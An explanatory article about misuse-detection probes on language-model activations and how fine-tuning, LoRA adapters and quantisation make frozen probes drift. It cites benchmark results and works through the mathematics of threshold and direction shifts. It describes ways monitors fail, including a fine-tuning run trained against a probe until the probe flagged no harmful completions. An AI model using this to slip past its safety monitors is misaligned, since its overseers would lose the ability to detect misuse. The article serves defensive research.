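# Misuse-detection probes on fine-tuned and adapter-customised language models

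## What is a misuse-detection probe, and what changes when a customer adapts the model?

A misuse-detection probe is a small classifier attached to a large language model. It takes as input the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt, rather than the prompt's text, and estimates whether the user is asking for something harmful, such as help with a biological weapon or with breaking into a computer network. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both run such probes on live traffic, mainly because a probe adds almost no computation to what the model already does.

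A provider fits the probe to the released model, but many customers want a modified version, such as one trained further on their own contracts, support tickets or code. The modified model computes different numbers from the same prompt. Because the probe weighs those numbers in a fixed way, it may no longer work. Experiments on open models, most of them published since June 2026, suggest that ordinary fine-tuning often makes the probe less accurate.

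### Building a probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces an activation for every token, a vector of often several thousand numbers that the next layer takes as input. Many properties of a text correspond roughly to directions in the space of these vectors. If harmfulness does, a very simple classifier can detect it.

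Training a probe starts with labelled prompts. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, used about 70,000, half of them attempts to get information about building bioweapons and half harmless. Claude 3.5 models wrote the prompts from a list of permitted and restricted content, and the team varied them with ciphers, other languages and jailbreak templates (stock wordings meant to get a model past its refusals). The harmless prompts need as much care as the harmful ones, because if none of them resemble attacks, a probe could simply learn to flag the topic. For a probe against cyber-attacks, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, included harmless requests that look like attacks, such as a question about how intruders broke into Equifax in 2017.

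The engineer then runs every prompt through the released model and records the activations at one layer, often near the middle of the stack. A prompt of T tokens yields T vectors, h₁ to h_T. The simplest way to pool them into one vector is to take their average, x = (h₁ + … + h_T)/T. Many engineers also standardise the result, subtracting each coordinate's mean over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation, so that coordinates with large values do not dominate the fit. The probe stores these means and standard deviations, which are computed from the released model's activations.

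Logistic regression supplies the rest. It finds a weight vector w and a constant b that give each prompt a score

s(x) = w·x + b

such that σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) comes close to 1 on harmful prompts and close to 0 on benign ones. Formally, the fit minimises the sum of −log σ(s) over the harmful prompts and −log(1 − σ(s)) over the benign ones. For a model whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, the fitted probe consists of 4,097 numbers. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score measures how far a prompt's activation lies along it.

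Averaging token scores over a long prompt can hide a short harmful passage. For example, if 100 tokens in a 10,000-token prompt are harmful and score +4 each, while the rest score −2, the average is −1.94, barely different from that of a harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tried an exponential moving average, in which each new token's score counts for half and the running value for the other half, and used its highest value anywhere in the prompt. In this invented example, the moving average climbs from −2 to about 3.8 within five harmful tokens.

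Kramár and colleagues found that this remedy increased false alarms on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their plain averaging probe missed 99% of attacks buried in very long prompts and flagged 0.5% of harmless long prompts. The version with a moving average missed under 2% of the attacks, but it flagged 13.6% of the harmless long prompts and three quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. They settled on a nonlinear design that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. All of these failures came from a change in the prompts while the model stayed the same. Customisation changes the model too, so the same prompt produces different activations.

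### Thresholds and error rates

The system flags a prompt when the probe's score is at or above a set threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts flagged, and the true-positive rate is the share of harmful prompts flagged. The probe's operating point is these two rates at the deployed threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen benign one, and it does not depend on the threshold.

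Suppose a probe scores five benign prompts at −3, −2, −1, 0 and 1 and four harmful ones at 0.5, 2, 3 and 4, and the threshold is 1.5. The probe flags none of the benign prompts and three of the four harmful ones, so its operating point is a false-positive rate of 0% and a true-positive rate of 75%. The harmful prompt scores higher in 19 of the 20 possible pairs of one harmful and one benign prompt, so the AUROC is 0.95.

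If every score rises by 2 and the threshold stays the same, the AUROC is still 0.95 because the order of the prompts hasn't changed, but the probe now flags two of the five benign prompts, a false-positive rate of 40%. If the original scores fall by 2, the AUROC is again 0.95, but the probe catches only one harmful prompt in four. An evaluator who looked only at AUROC would miss both changes, so testing a probe fitted on one model and run on another requires both the AUROC and the error rates at the threshold in use.

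Probes used in production need very low false-positive rates. On a million benign prompts a day, a 1% rate means 10,000 false alarms daily. Ordinary AUROC is a poor guide to performance at low rates, since most of the area it measures lies at false-positive rates that no provider would accept. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a logarithmic-scale version that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

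The threshold a provider chooses depends on how benign prompts score on the released model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared probes with other classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a later Anthropic paper. For each classifier, they chose the threshold at which it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. With 10,000 benign conversations, only ten would reach that threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2.

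A frozen probe keeps the weights, input scaling and threshold that the provider set on the released model. It becomes a stale probe if its performance on a customised variant falls below a stated limit. The limit is a choice, so a probe may be stale under one limit but not under another.

### Why providers want probes

An alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads the conversation. Sharma and colleagues, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), protected Claude with two of them, one for the prompt and one for the reply. According to the summary in *Exstill* (2026), the share of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%, while running the system took 23.7% more compute. A probe avoids most of that extra compute because it uses activations the guarded model has already computed.

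The study of representation re-use tested this on models of the Claude 3 Sonnet family, with bioweapons as the subject. It tried both probes and an intermediate design that shares the guarded model's layers and retrains only a copy of the last layer as a classifier.

| Classifier | Extra computation, as a share of the guarded model's | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average | 0.1% (illustrative) | below the smallest separate classifier |
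| Probe, moving average | 0.1% (illustrative) | between the 2% and 9% separate classifiers |
| Probe on an added question about harmfulness | 3% | similar to the moving average |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | about level with the 25% separate classifier |
| Separate classifiers, four sizes | 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% | rising with size |

Cunningham and colleagues marked three of the compute figures as illustrative because the true ones would reveal confidential details of the architecture. The study tested detection on a fixed set of prompts. Red-teamers wrote some of these prompts, but they were attacking other classifiers, so the study did not measure how well the probes withstand attacks aimed at them.

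Published figures are enough to estimate roughly how much less compute a probe needs than a separate classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a worked example with 46 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers per layer. A probe that reads every layer needs two operations per number, or about 377,000 per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

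That later paper also used a probe in a cascade, where a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more compute. The probe read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the second stage was a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for escalated exchanges was a weighted sum, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The system was tested on a month of production traffic from December 2025 in a shadow deployment, meaning its verdicts did not reach users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. It used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run one of the team's earlier classifiers on every exchange. This system did undergo adversarial testing, and red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in about 1,700 hours of attempts. Cunningham and colleagues also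 found that the errors of a probe and a text classifier overlap less than those of two text classifiers, which is a reason to keep the probe even when compute is not a constraint.

*Exstill* reports Anthropic's estimate that this kind of system adds roughly 1% compute overhead on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. More recently, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, describes the same two stages as its defence against cyber misuse. A probe on internal activations screens all traffic and sends what it flags to a separate language model, and the system uses both verdicts to decide whether to block the conversation.

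In a January 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues similarly report that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini. Their chosen probe had a weighted test error of 2.64%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using Flash for the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain worked better than using either alone, though the error bars are wide. The probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

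These measurements all come from models as the laboratories trained them. They show that a probe is worth having on a released model, but not how well it performs after a customer has changed the weights.

### Fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of a prompt and the reply that the customer would like to see. Through a provider's service the customer uploads a file of such pairs, perhaps chooses a few settings such as the number of passes over the data, and receives the name of a private model to call. The provider's computers do the training. They adjust the weights to make each desired reply y more probable given its prompt, by minimising

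−Σ log p(y_t | prompt, y₁, …, y_(t−1))

over the tokens of the reply. Nothing in this objective refers to a probe, or to keeping the activations where they were. The training moves them wherever that helps to predict the replies.

Full fine-tuning may change every weight in the model, which is expensive and leaves the provider with a complete new copy to store for every customer. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the common economy. It leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

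W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so together they hold 131,072 trainable numbers, or 0.78% as many as W. In practice, a constant factor multiplies BA, and B starts at zero so that training begins from the released model's exact behaviour. The low rank limits the number of directions in which the correction can push a matrix's output, but not how far it can push.

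An operator can use the resulting adapter in two ways. The first is to keep it as a separate small file and attach it at run time, so that the machine computes Wx and B(Ax) and adds them. One copy of the released model can then serve hundreds of customers, with a different A and B for each request. The second is to add BA to W once and store the sum. This merged model runs as fast as the original, but each customer needs a full copy. Both methods produce the same activations apart from rounding, so the choice mainly affects how a probe is deployed. With run-time adapters, the operator knows which customer's adapter is active on a given request and could, in principle, load a matching probe or threshold with it.

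QLoRA reduces the memory needed for training by storing the fixed weights in compressed form, at about 4 bits each instead of the usual 16, and expanding them piece by piece during computation. The compressed weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 4 gigabytes rather than 16. The adapter stays at higher precision. Compression is a second source of change for a probe, because rounding the weights slightly alters the activations even before training. A customer may also train an adapter on the compressed model and then attach it to the uncompressed one, a combination that never occurred in training.

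A separate text classifier does not have this problem, because fine-tuning the guarded model leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. If the classifier reads only the prompt, it gives a prompt the same score whichever variant answers. If it also reads replies, a variant that writes in an unfamiliar style can produce text unlike the classifier's training data, but the classifier still computes the same function. The retrained-layer design in the table above is not independent in this way because, like a probe, it takes its input from the guarded model.

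Combining a probe with a text classifier gives partial protection. In a cascade, the classifier examines only what the probe sends it, so a harmful prompt that scores too low on a customised variant never reaches the more robust second stage. If harmless prompts score too high, the cascade uses more computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the total as C₁ + f·C₂, where C₁ and C₂ are the computation used by the first and second stages and f is the share of harmless traffic that goes on to the second. If the probe uses 0.1% of the guarded model's computation and the classifier uses 25%, the total is about 1.5% when f is 5.5%. If the scores on a variant drift upwards until f is 40%, the total rises to 10.1%, nearly seven times as much, though still less than half the computation needed to run the classifier on everything.

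### Who controls the model

How much any of this matters to a provider depends on who runs the customised variant.

| Setting | The customer controls | The provider or host controls |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning service | training examples, a few settings, prompts | training procedure, weights, activations, probe |
| Host that serves customers' adapters | training data and method, the adapter file, prompts | released model's weights, activations, probe |
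| Downloaded weights | everything | nothing after the download |

The provider is in the strongest position in a fine-tuning service. It can inspect the training file, run any test on the finished variant before the customer can use it, and read the activations on every request. But the customer still chooses the training data, which indirectly influences the activations the probe reads.

A host that accepts finished adapters knows less, because it receives only the matrices A and B. The customer may have trained them anywhere, on any data and with any objective. The host can still test the variant and read its activations, because the variant runs on its machines. The host may be a different company from the developer of the released model, in which case it has to get a probe from someone else or fit one itself.

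A determined user who has downloaded a model's weights can run the model without the probe, so they don't need to defeat it by fine-tuning. Even a frozen probe that worked perfectly on every possible variant would add no protection against this user. However, a company that fine-tunes an open model and offers it to the public may want a probe to screen its users' requests. Like a provider, it then has a variant to protect and a probe fitted on a different model.

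## How can fine-tuning break a probe that nobody has touched?

A frozen probe applies the same formula to every variant, so if its output for a prompt changes, its input must have changed. Suppose an adapter alters a matrix in layer 5 and the probe reads layer 16. For the same prompt, layer 5 now produces slightly different vectors, which change the input to layer 6 and, through it, each later layer. By layer 16, the original activation x has become xᵥ = x + δ, where δ is the displacement for that prompt. Changes to layers above 16 don't affect the probe, because the model computes those layers later.

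The probe still uses its old weights and constant:

s(xᵥ) = w·(x + δ) + b = s(x) + w·δ

The score therefore changes by w·δ, which depends only on the part of the displacement that lies along w. If δ is perpendicular to w, w·δ = 0 and the score stays the same, however far the activation has moved. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, call the directions a probe cannot register the "probe-invisible subspace". For one linear probe on activations of 4,096 numbers, this subspace has 4,095 dimensions. A displacement in a random direction typically has about 1/64 of its length along w, since √4,096 = 64.

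Much of the change fine-tuning makes to the activations could therefore be harmless to the probe. But fine-tuning doesn't move activations at random, and a small movement along the probe's weight vector w can do more damage than a large one perpendicular to it. The stored input scaling can magnify the damage. If a coordinate had a standard deviation of 0.05 on the released model, the scaling turns a shift of 0.1 into one of two standard deviations.

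The total distance that activations have moved is therefore a different measurement from how far the direction a probe needs has moved. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports both for models fine-tuned with a form of reinforcement learning. Both changed little in the early layers and much more in the middle and late ones. However, that direction separated reasoning from factual recall, and a direction for harmfulness may behave differently.

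### Four effects on the scores

Over many prompts, the displacements can shift all the scores together, change their spread, rotate the harmful–benign direction away from w, or remove the distinction between harmful and benign prompts. A single fine-tuning run can do several of these at once.

In a common translation, every prompt moves by the same vector t, so every score changes by the same amount:

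sᵥ = s + w·t

As in the earlier example where every score rose by 2, the error rates change but AUROC does not. Moving the threshold by w·t restores the original error rates exactly.

There is good evidence that fine-tuning on a narrow subject produces such translations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters with their originals on 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. The difference in activations, averaged across texts at each of the first five tokens, carried a clear trace of the training subject. Averaging would largely have cancelled the differences out if each text had moved in its own direction. Adding a scaled copy of the average difference to a model's activations made the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning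 data mostly removed this trace.

The researchers did not test any misuse probes. A model fine-tuned on penetration-testing reports might shift every prompt towards the harmful side of a cyber-attack probe, but only if t has a component along w. The effect also depends on which tokens the probe reads. If the shift affected only the first five tokens of a 500-token prompt, averaging over the whole prompt would reduce it to 1% of its size.

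*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives another example, in which fine-tuning used the probe itself as a training signal. The frozen probe's average score fell on both harmful and benign completions until the probe flagged no harmful ones, although the two classes remained separable. A new threshold would fully fix this only if both classes' scores had fallen by the same amount.

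Fine-tuning can also change the spread of the scores. If it stretches all of them by the same positive factor k and adds a constant c, then

sᵥ = k·s + c

and the order is again unchanged. A threshold τ has to become kτ + c. A shift or a stretch could produce the pattern in one comparison in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), where AUROC rose by 0.003 while the false-positive rate at a threshold set for 1% grew almost sixfold.

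Fine-tuning can break a probe by spreading the scores more widely within each class, even if the averages don't change. Suppose benign and harmful scores are normally distributed with means of 0 and 2.8, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign prompts and 68% of harmful ones. If both standard deviations grow to 1.5, the same threshold flags 6% of benign prompts and 62% of harmful ones. Raising the threshold to 3.49 brings the false-positive rate back to 1%, but the probe then catches only 32% of harmful prompts.

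A rotation changes the direction in which harmful prompts differ from benign ones. Let Δᵥ be the average activation of harmful prompts on the variant minus the average of benign ones. The frozen probe registers only

w·Δᵥ = |w| |Δᵥ| cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Δᵥ. The model may still separate the two kinds of prompt perfectly well, but partly in a direction that the probe ignores.

Fine-tuning causes a real loss when no direction separates the two classes as well as before. The size of the loss is easiest to define if both classes have the same covariance matrix Σᵥ, which records how much activations within a class vary in each direction. If w is the frozen probe's direction and Δᵥ is the difference between the class means, the probe separates the classes by w·Δᵥ/√(wᵀΣᵥw) standard deviations, while the best possible linear probe achieves √(ΔᵥᵀΣᵥ⁻¹Δᵥ). A new direction can recover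 the difference between these two numbers, but not a drop in the second caused by fine-tuning.

| Effect of fine-tuning | AUROC of the frozen probe | What a new threshold does | What a new direction does |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores shift equally | unchanged | restores both error rates | unnecessary |
| All scores stretch equally | unchanged | restores both error rates | unnecessary |
| Scores scatter more within each class | falls | restores the false-positive rate only | helps if prompts scatter less along another direction |
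| The harmful–benign direction rotates away from w | usually falls | restores the false-positive rate only | restores detection |
| The distinction disappears from the layer | falls | restores the false-positive rate only | cannot help |

If the layer no longer encodes the distinction linearly, a provider could still try a nonlinear probe, another layer or a separate text classifier.

### What a rotation costs

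A standard model of detection gives the cost of a rotation. Assume that benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ, and harmful scores follow one with mean μ₁ and the same σ. The separation, written d′ (the prime is part of the name), is the gap between the means in units of the spread:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ

For a random harmful score S₁ and a random benign score S₀, AUROC is the probability that S₁ − S₀ is positive. The difference of two independent normal variables is itself normal. Its mean here is μ₁ − μ₀ = d′σ. The variances add up to 2σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. The mean therefore lies d′/√2 standard deviations above zero, and

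AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

In a simple case, the activations form two round clouds, with standard deviation σ in every direction and centres a distance D apart. If w is a unit vector pointing from the benign centre to the harmful one, then d′ = D/σ. If fine-tuning turns the line between the centres by an angle θ without changing its length, the gap along w shrinks to D cos θ. The spread along w is still σ, because a round cloud has the same spread in every direction, so the separation falls from d′ to d′ cos θ.

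In the earlier example, d′ was 2.8, which gives an AUROC of Φ(1.98), or about 0.976. A rotation of 30° multiplies d′ by 0.866, reducing it to about 2.42 and the AUROC to about 0.957. The following table extends the calculation to larger angles. Its last column assumes that the provider resets the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts.

| Rotation | Separation d′ | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
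|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.80 | 0.976 | 68% |
| 30° | 2.42 | 0.957 | 54% |
| 45° | 1.98 | 0.919 | 36% |
| 60° | 1.40 | 0.839 | 18% |
| 90° | 0 | 0.500 | 1% |

A 30° rotation lowers AUROC by only 0.02, but the share of harmful prompts the probe catches falls by 14 percentage points at the false-positive rate a provider might want.

These figures assume that the distance between the centres stays the same, but fine-tuning can change it. For example, fine-tuning might keep the gap of 2.8 along w and add a gap of 1.62 at right angles to it. The harmful–benign direction would then rotate by 30°, but the frozen probe would work as well as before. A probe fitted to the variant would do better, with a separation of 3.23. The frozen probe's 2.8 is 87% of that, which equals cos 30°. So cos θ gives the share of the variant's separation that the frozen probe captures, but not whether the probe performs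 worse than it did on the released model.

Real activations do not form round clouds. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) predicted from the angle that probes on four pairs of models would keep 82 to 86% of their separation, but they kept 88 to 98%. Part of the rotation may have been in directions perpendicular to w. An angle alone is therefore weak evidence that a probe has failed.

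### Does fine-tuning move the information or erase it?

A variant can give exactly the same replies as the original model and still need a different probe, because a model can rearrange its activations without losing information. For example, a variant could swap the first two coordinates at the probe's layer and swap them back in the next layer. Its replies would not change, but a probe that relies on the first coordinate would use the wrong number. Lee and Kondor prove a general version of this for the last layer. If two models give identical outputs, then under standard technical conditions their last-layer activations h and hᵥ are related by hᵥ = Mh + t, where M is invertible. A linear probe moved from the first model to the second keeps its scores only if its weights change from w to (M⁻¹)ᵀw and its constant changes to match.

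Fine-tuning starts from the released model's weights, so it seems unlikely to rearrange all of the model's internal representations. Some of the best evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn a dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. If a dictionary learned on one model also rebuilds another model's activations, the two models must use much the same set of directions.

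In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether a dictionary trained on a base model (one trained only to continue text) also works on the chat model fine-tuned from it. They replaced a middle layer's activations in the chat model with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict the next token survived. On Mistral-7B, according to Tsatsos's summary, the base model's dictionary preserved 98.85% of that ability, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model. Transfer also worked on the much smaller Qwen 1.5 0.5B.

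Reusing a base model's dictionary on the chat model failed for Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat versions had unusually different weights. On the other two models, the dictionaries could not reconstruct a few extremely large activations. These were less than 1% of activations and occurred mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. Kissane and colleagues excluded them from most of their measurements. A probe that reads a single formatting token could be more exposed to such failures than one that averages over the prompt. For Mistral-7B, training the base dictionary on another 5 million tokens made it about as good as one trained from scratch on 800 million.

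In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to six models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths each. Their dictionaries had 65,536 features and used 100 of them for each activation. On chat models reading chat text, the base dictionaries were about 7 to 8% worse, measured by the share of variance they left unexplained. Most of this decline, about 5%, came from switching the text from web pages to conversations. Switching from the base to the chat model added only 2 to 3%. Qwen2.5 showed hardly any decline, perhaps because its base models had already seen many conversations in training.

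The base dictionary can reconstruct the chat model's activations well even when different features are active on the same prompts. Galichin and colleagues selected the roughly 13 to 17% of tokens on which the base and chat activations differed most. The base dictionary still captured much of what was distinctive about the chat activations, but of all the features active in either model on such a token, only 10 to 50% were active in both. They call this feature drift: fine-tuning changes when existing features become active and adds few new ones. A frozen probe's score depends on which features are active, because each contributes in proportion to its component along w.

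Their case study of Gemma-2-2B is more relevant to misuse probes. For the base and chat versions of the model, they each listed the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful prompts compared with harmless ones. Only five features appeared on both lists. They then tried to use each list to rebuild the direction that controls refusals in the chat model. Removing the direction built from the chat model's features reduced the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the base model's features reduced it only to about 70%. Chat-tuning had apparently changed which features mark a request as harmful. Some of the difference may be due to formatting, since the chat model received its usual template and the base model a plain one. Turning a base model into a chat model is also usually a larger change than a customer's fine-tuning.

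Fine-tuning may also add new concepts. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) use a method that learns one dictionary for both models, and note that earlier work found concepts with no direction in the base model. New directions do not by themselves harm a frozen probe, since any that are perpendicular to w do not affect its score.

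Fine-tuning appears to take much longer to erase what a model has learned than to change its behaviour. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the deleted rules in their output. But when a deleted rule appeared in the input, their activations were still nearly the same as for an equivalent rule that had been kept, and they still predicted the continuation correctly. This ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training. A model first trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one behaved similarly.

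The learning rate, the size of each training step, also affects the two processes differently. In the artificial grammar, the time to suppress a behaviour was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time to erode the representation was inversely proportional to its square. A tenfold higher rate would therefore suppress the behaviour in a tenth of the steps but erode the representation in a hundredth. If language models follow the same rule, a short fine-tuning run at a low learning rate could stop a variant from refusing harmful requests without eroding the distinction a probe needs, while a long run at a high rate would be more likely to erode it. Luo and colleagues did not test harmfulness, so this is an extrapolation.

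### The refitting test

A more direct check on a particular variant is to fit a new probe to its activations, using the same labelled prompts and layer as the original fit. If the new probe is about as accurate as the old one was on the released model, the variant still contains a usable signal and the old probe was reading it along the wrong direction. If the new probe is no more accurate on the variant than the old one, the signal may be gone.

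The result can be expressed as the share of the lost AUROC that refitting recovers:

recovery = (refitted − frozen)/(original − frozen)

For instance, if a probe scores 0.95 on the released model and 0.85 on the variant, refitting that raises the variant score to 0.94 recovers 0.09 of the 0.10 lost, or 90%.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, ran this test on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Across 42 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and random seed, the median recovery was 0.981. Duan concludes that fine-tuning usually moves the signal rather than erasing it. Two-dimensional projections of the activations support this conclusion, showing that the two classes remain separate in the updated models but have shifted from their original positions.

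A common shift or stretch leaves AUROC unchanged, so neither can explain the losses that Duan's refitted probes recovered. Rotation is the natural explanation, though uneven changes in spread could also contribute. A shift may also have occurred, but this test would not detect it. Duan calls the study "behavioral, not mechanistic" and does not identify which directions moved. The median also does not show how poorly the worst cells recovered, which would matter most to a provider.

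A refitted probe with high recovery may not be using the same signal as the old one. Traces of the prompt's words remain in the model's activations even if fine-tuning has erased information about harm, so the probe could exploit vocabulary that happens to differ between the harmful and harmless examples. Tsatsos found that a classifier using only short strings of characters reached an AUROC of 0.728 on a prompt set designed to put alarming words in both classes. The probes scored higher, at 0.878 to 0.931, but on less carefully balanced prompts a word-based shortcut could account for more of the recovery. Testing the refitted probe on prompts from a different source and comparing it with a text-only classifier would help rule this out.

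A low recovery also doesn't prove that fine-tuning erased the signal. The signal may have moved to another layer or become nonlinear, or there may be too few labelled prompts to find it again. Duan's probes had at most about 700 training prompts each, while an activation in models of this size has thousands of coordinates. With so few examples, many directions fit the training data equally well, and some will do badly on new prompts.

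## How often do probes lose accuracy after routine fine-tuning?

Published estimates range from almost never to about half the time. In Duan's benchmark of 2,520 cases, 45% of frozen probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC after the underlying model was fine-tuned. Tsatsos reused probes for harmful requests after much heavier retraining, and none lost more than 0.02 AUROC. Much of the gap seems to come from differences in what the probes detect. The two studies' results largely agree on the one set of prompts they share.

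### Duan's benchmark

Duan fitted linear probes for four properties to two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The harmfulness probe, the closest of the four to misuse detection, used prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset with harm labels. The privacy probe detected personal data in text. The high-stakes probe distinguished high-stakes from low-stakes situations in synthetic prompts that covered the same topics. The "refusal-compliance" probe used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless questions share alarming words with dangerous ones, such as questions about killing a Python process and killing a person.

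Each dataset had at most 1,000 prompts, with 70% used for fitting and the rest for testing. The prompts were in the model's chat format, and each probe read the activation at the last prompt token from one of six layers (4, 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24). For each model, property and layer, Duan fitted five probes, each on a different random 85% of the training prompts.

The benchmark then applied twelve updates to the models:

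- five kinds of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision without any further training
- three rank-16 LoRA adapters, one for general instruction-following, one for refusal and safety behaviour, and one for rewriting text to remove personal data
- the same three adapters merged into the weights
- one QLoRA adapter for safety behaviour.

Each combination of model, property, update, layer and random subset is one cell. The full grid has 2,880 cells, but three kinds of quantisation had no public Gemma version, which leaves 2,520.

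Duan set two thresholds before the main run. A cell counts as a big drop if its AUROC falls by 0.05 or more, and as an operational failure if its final AUROC is below 0.70. Only probes with a starting AUROC of 0.75 or above were eligible, and all the probes met this requirement.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, 8-bit and 4-bit (bitsandbytes) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
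| Quantisation, weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, attached at run time | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

With any cutoff between 0.03 and 0.07, fewer than 7% of quantised cells count as big drops, compared with more than 35% in each of the three fine-tuned groups. The median LoRA cell did not have a big drop, but one cell in seven ended below 0.70, and the failures clustered in particular combinations of property and layer. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy at most depths, and QLoRA did the most damage in the middle layers.

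These percentages are less certain than the number of cells implies. The 720 LoRA cells come from only six trained adapters, three for each model, because the five random subsets changed the probe but not the adapter. Duan gives a 95% confidence interval of 39.8% to 47.0% for LoRA, which treats all 720 cells as independent. The uncertainty about a new customer's adapter must be larger. In addition, two of the three training subjects were safety and privacy, whereas a typical customer might train on contracts or support tickets.

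### Which probes lost the most

The rates differed even more by property, with a sevenfold gap between privacy and refusal-compliance. Duan's rate for each property averages over all twelve updates, so a third of the cells behind it are quantised models, which hardly ever lost accuracy. The published percentages imply that only 16 of the 768 big drops came from quantisation, none of them in the high-stakes group. The last two columns below exclude the quantised cells. For the other three properties, the share of big drops is a range because the paper does not break down the 16 drops by property.

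| Property | Median AUROC before | Median change, all updates | Big drops, all updates | Big drops, fine-tuned only | Below 0.70, fine-tuned only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 82–86% | 43% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 50–54% | 6% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 31% | 6% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 8–12% | 0% |

About half of the harmfulness probes therefore lost at least 0.05 after fine-tuning, but few became useless by the 0.70 standard. That standard is lenient for a probe that must run at a very low false-positive rate. Across all updates, the median harmfulness probe caught 10 percentage points fewer harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. This figure is rough because each test set had at most about 150 benign prompts, so a 1% rate allows only one or two false alarms.

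The privacy result applies only to finding personal data in a text. In *NeuroFilter*, Das and Fioretto (2026) fitted probes to detect attempts to make an AI assistant disclose information to someone who should not have it. Such a probe can't just look for personal data, because a diagnosis may be appropriate to share with a doctor but not with an insurance agent. It may therefore lose accuracy at a different rate.

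Duan conjectures that the privacy probe was so fragile because fine details, such as the presence of a phone number, may lie along directions in which activations vary little, and that fine-tuning displaces these directions more easily. Duan also points out that some of the adapters directly retrained the model's handling of personal data. That can't be the whole reason, because in a smaller follow-up the privacy probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 under each of three updates, only some of which concerned privacy.

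The training subject mattered more for harmfulness probes. In the same follow-up, they lost accuracy mainly under safety training, while the privacy adapter lowered their accuracy by only about 0.017. Part of QLoRA's higher rate of accuracy loss may therefore reflect its subject, since the only QLoRA adapter was for safety and the LoRA figures average over three subjects. Quantising the weights to 4 bits without any training had little effect on accuracy.

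### Ruling out other causes

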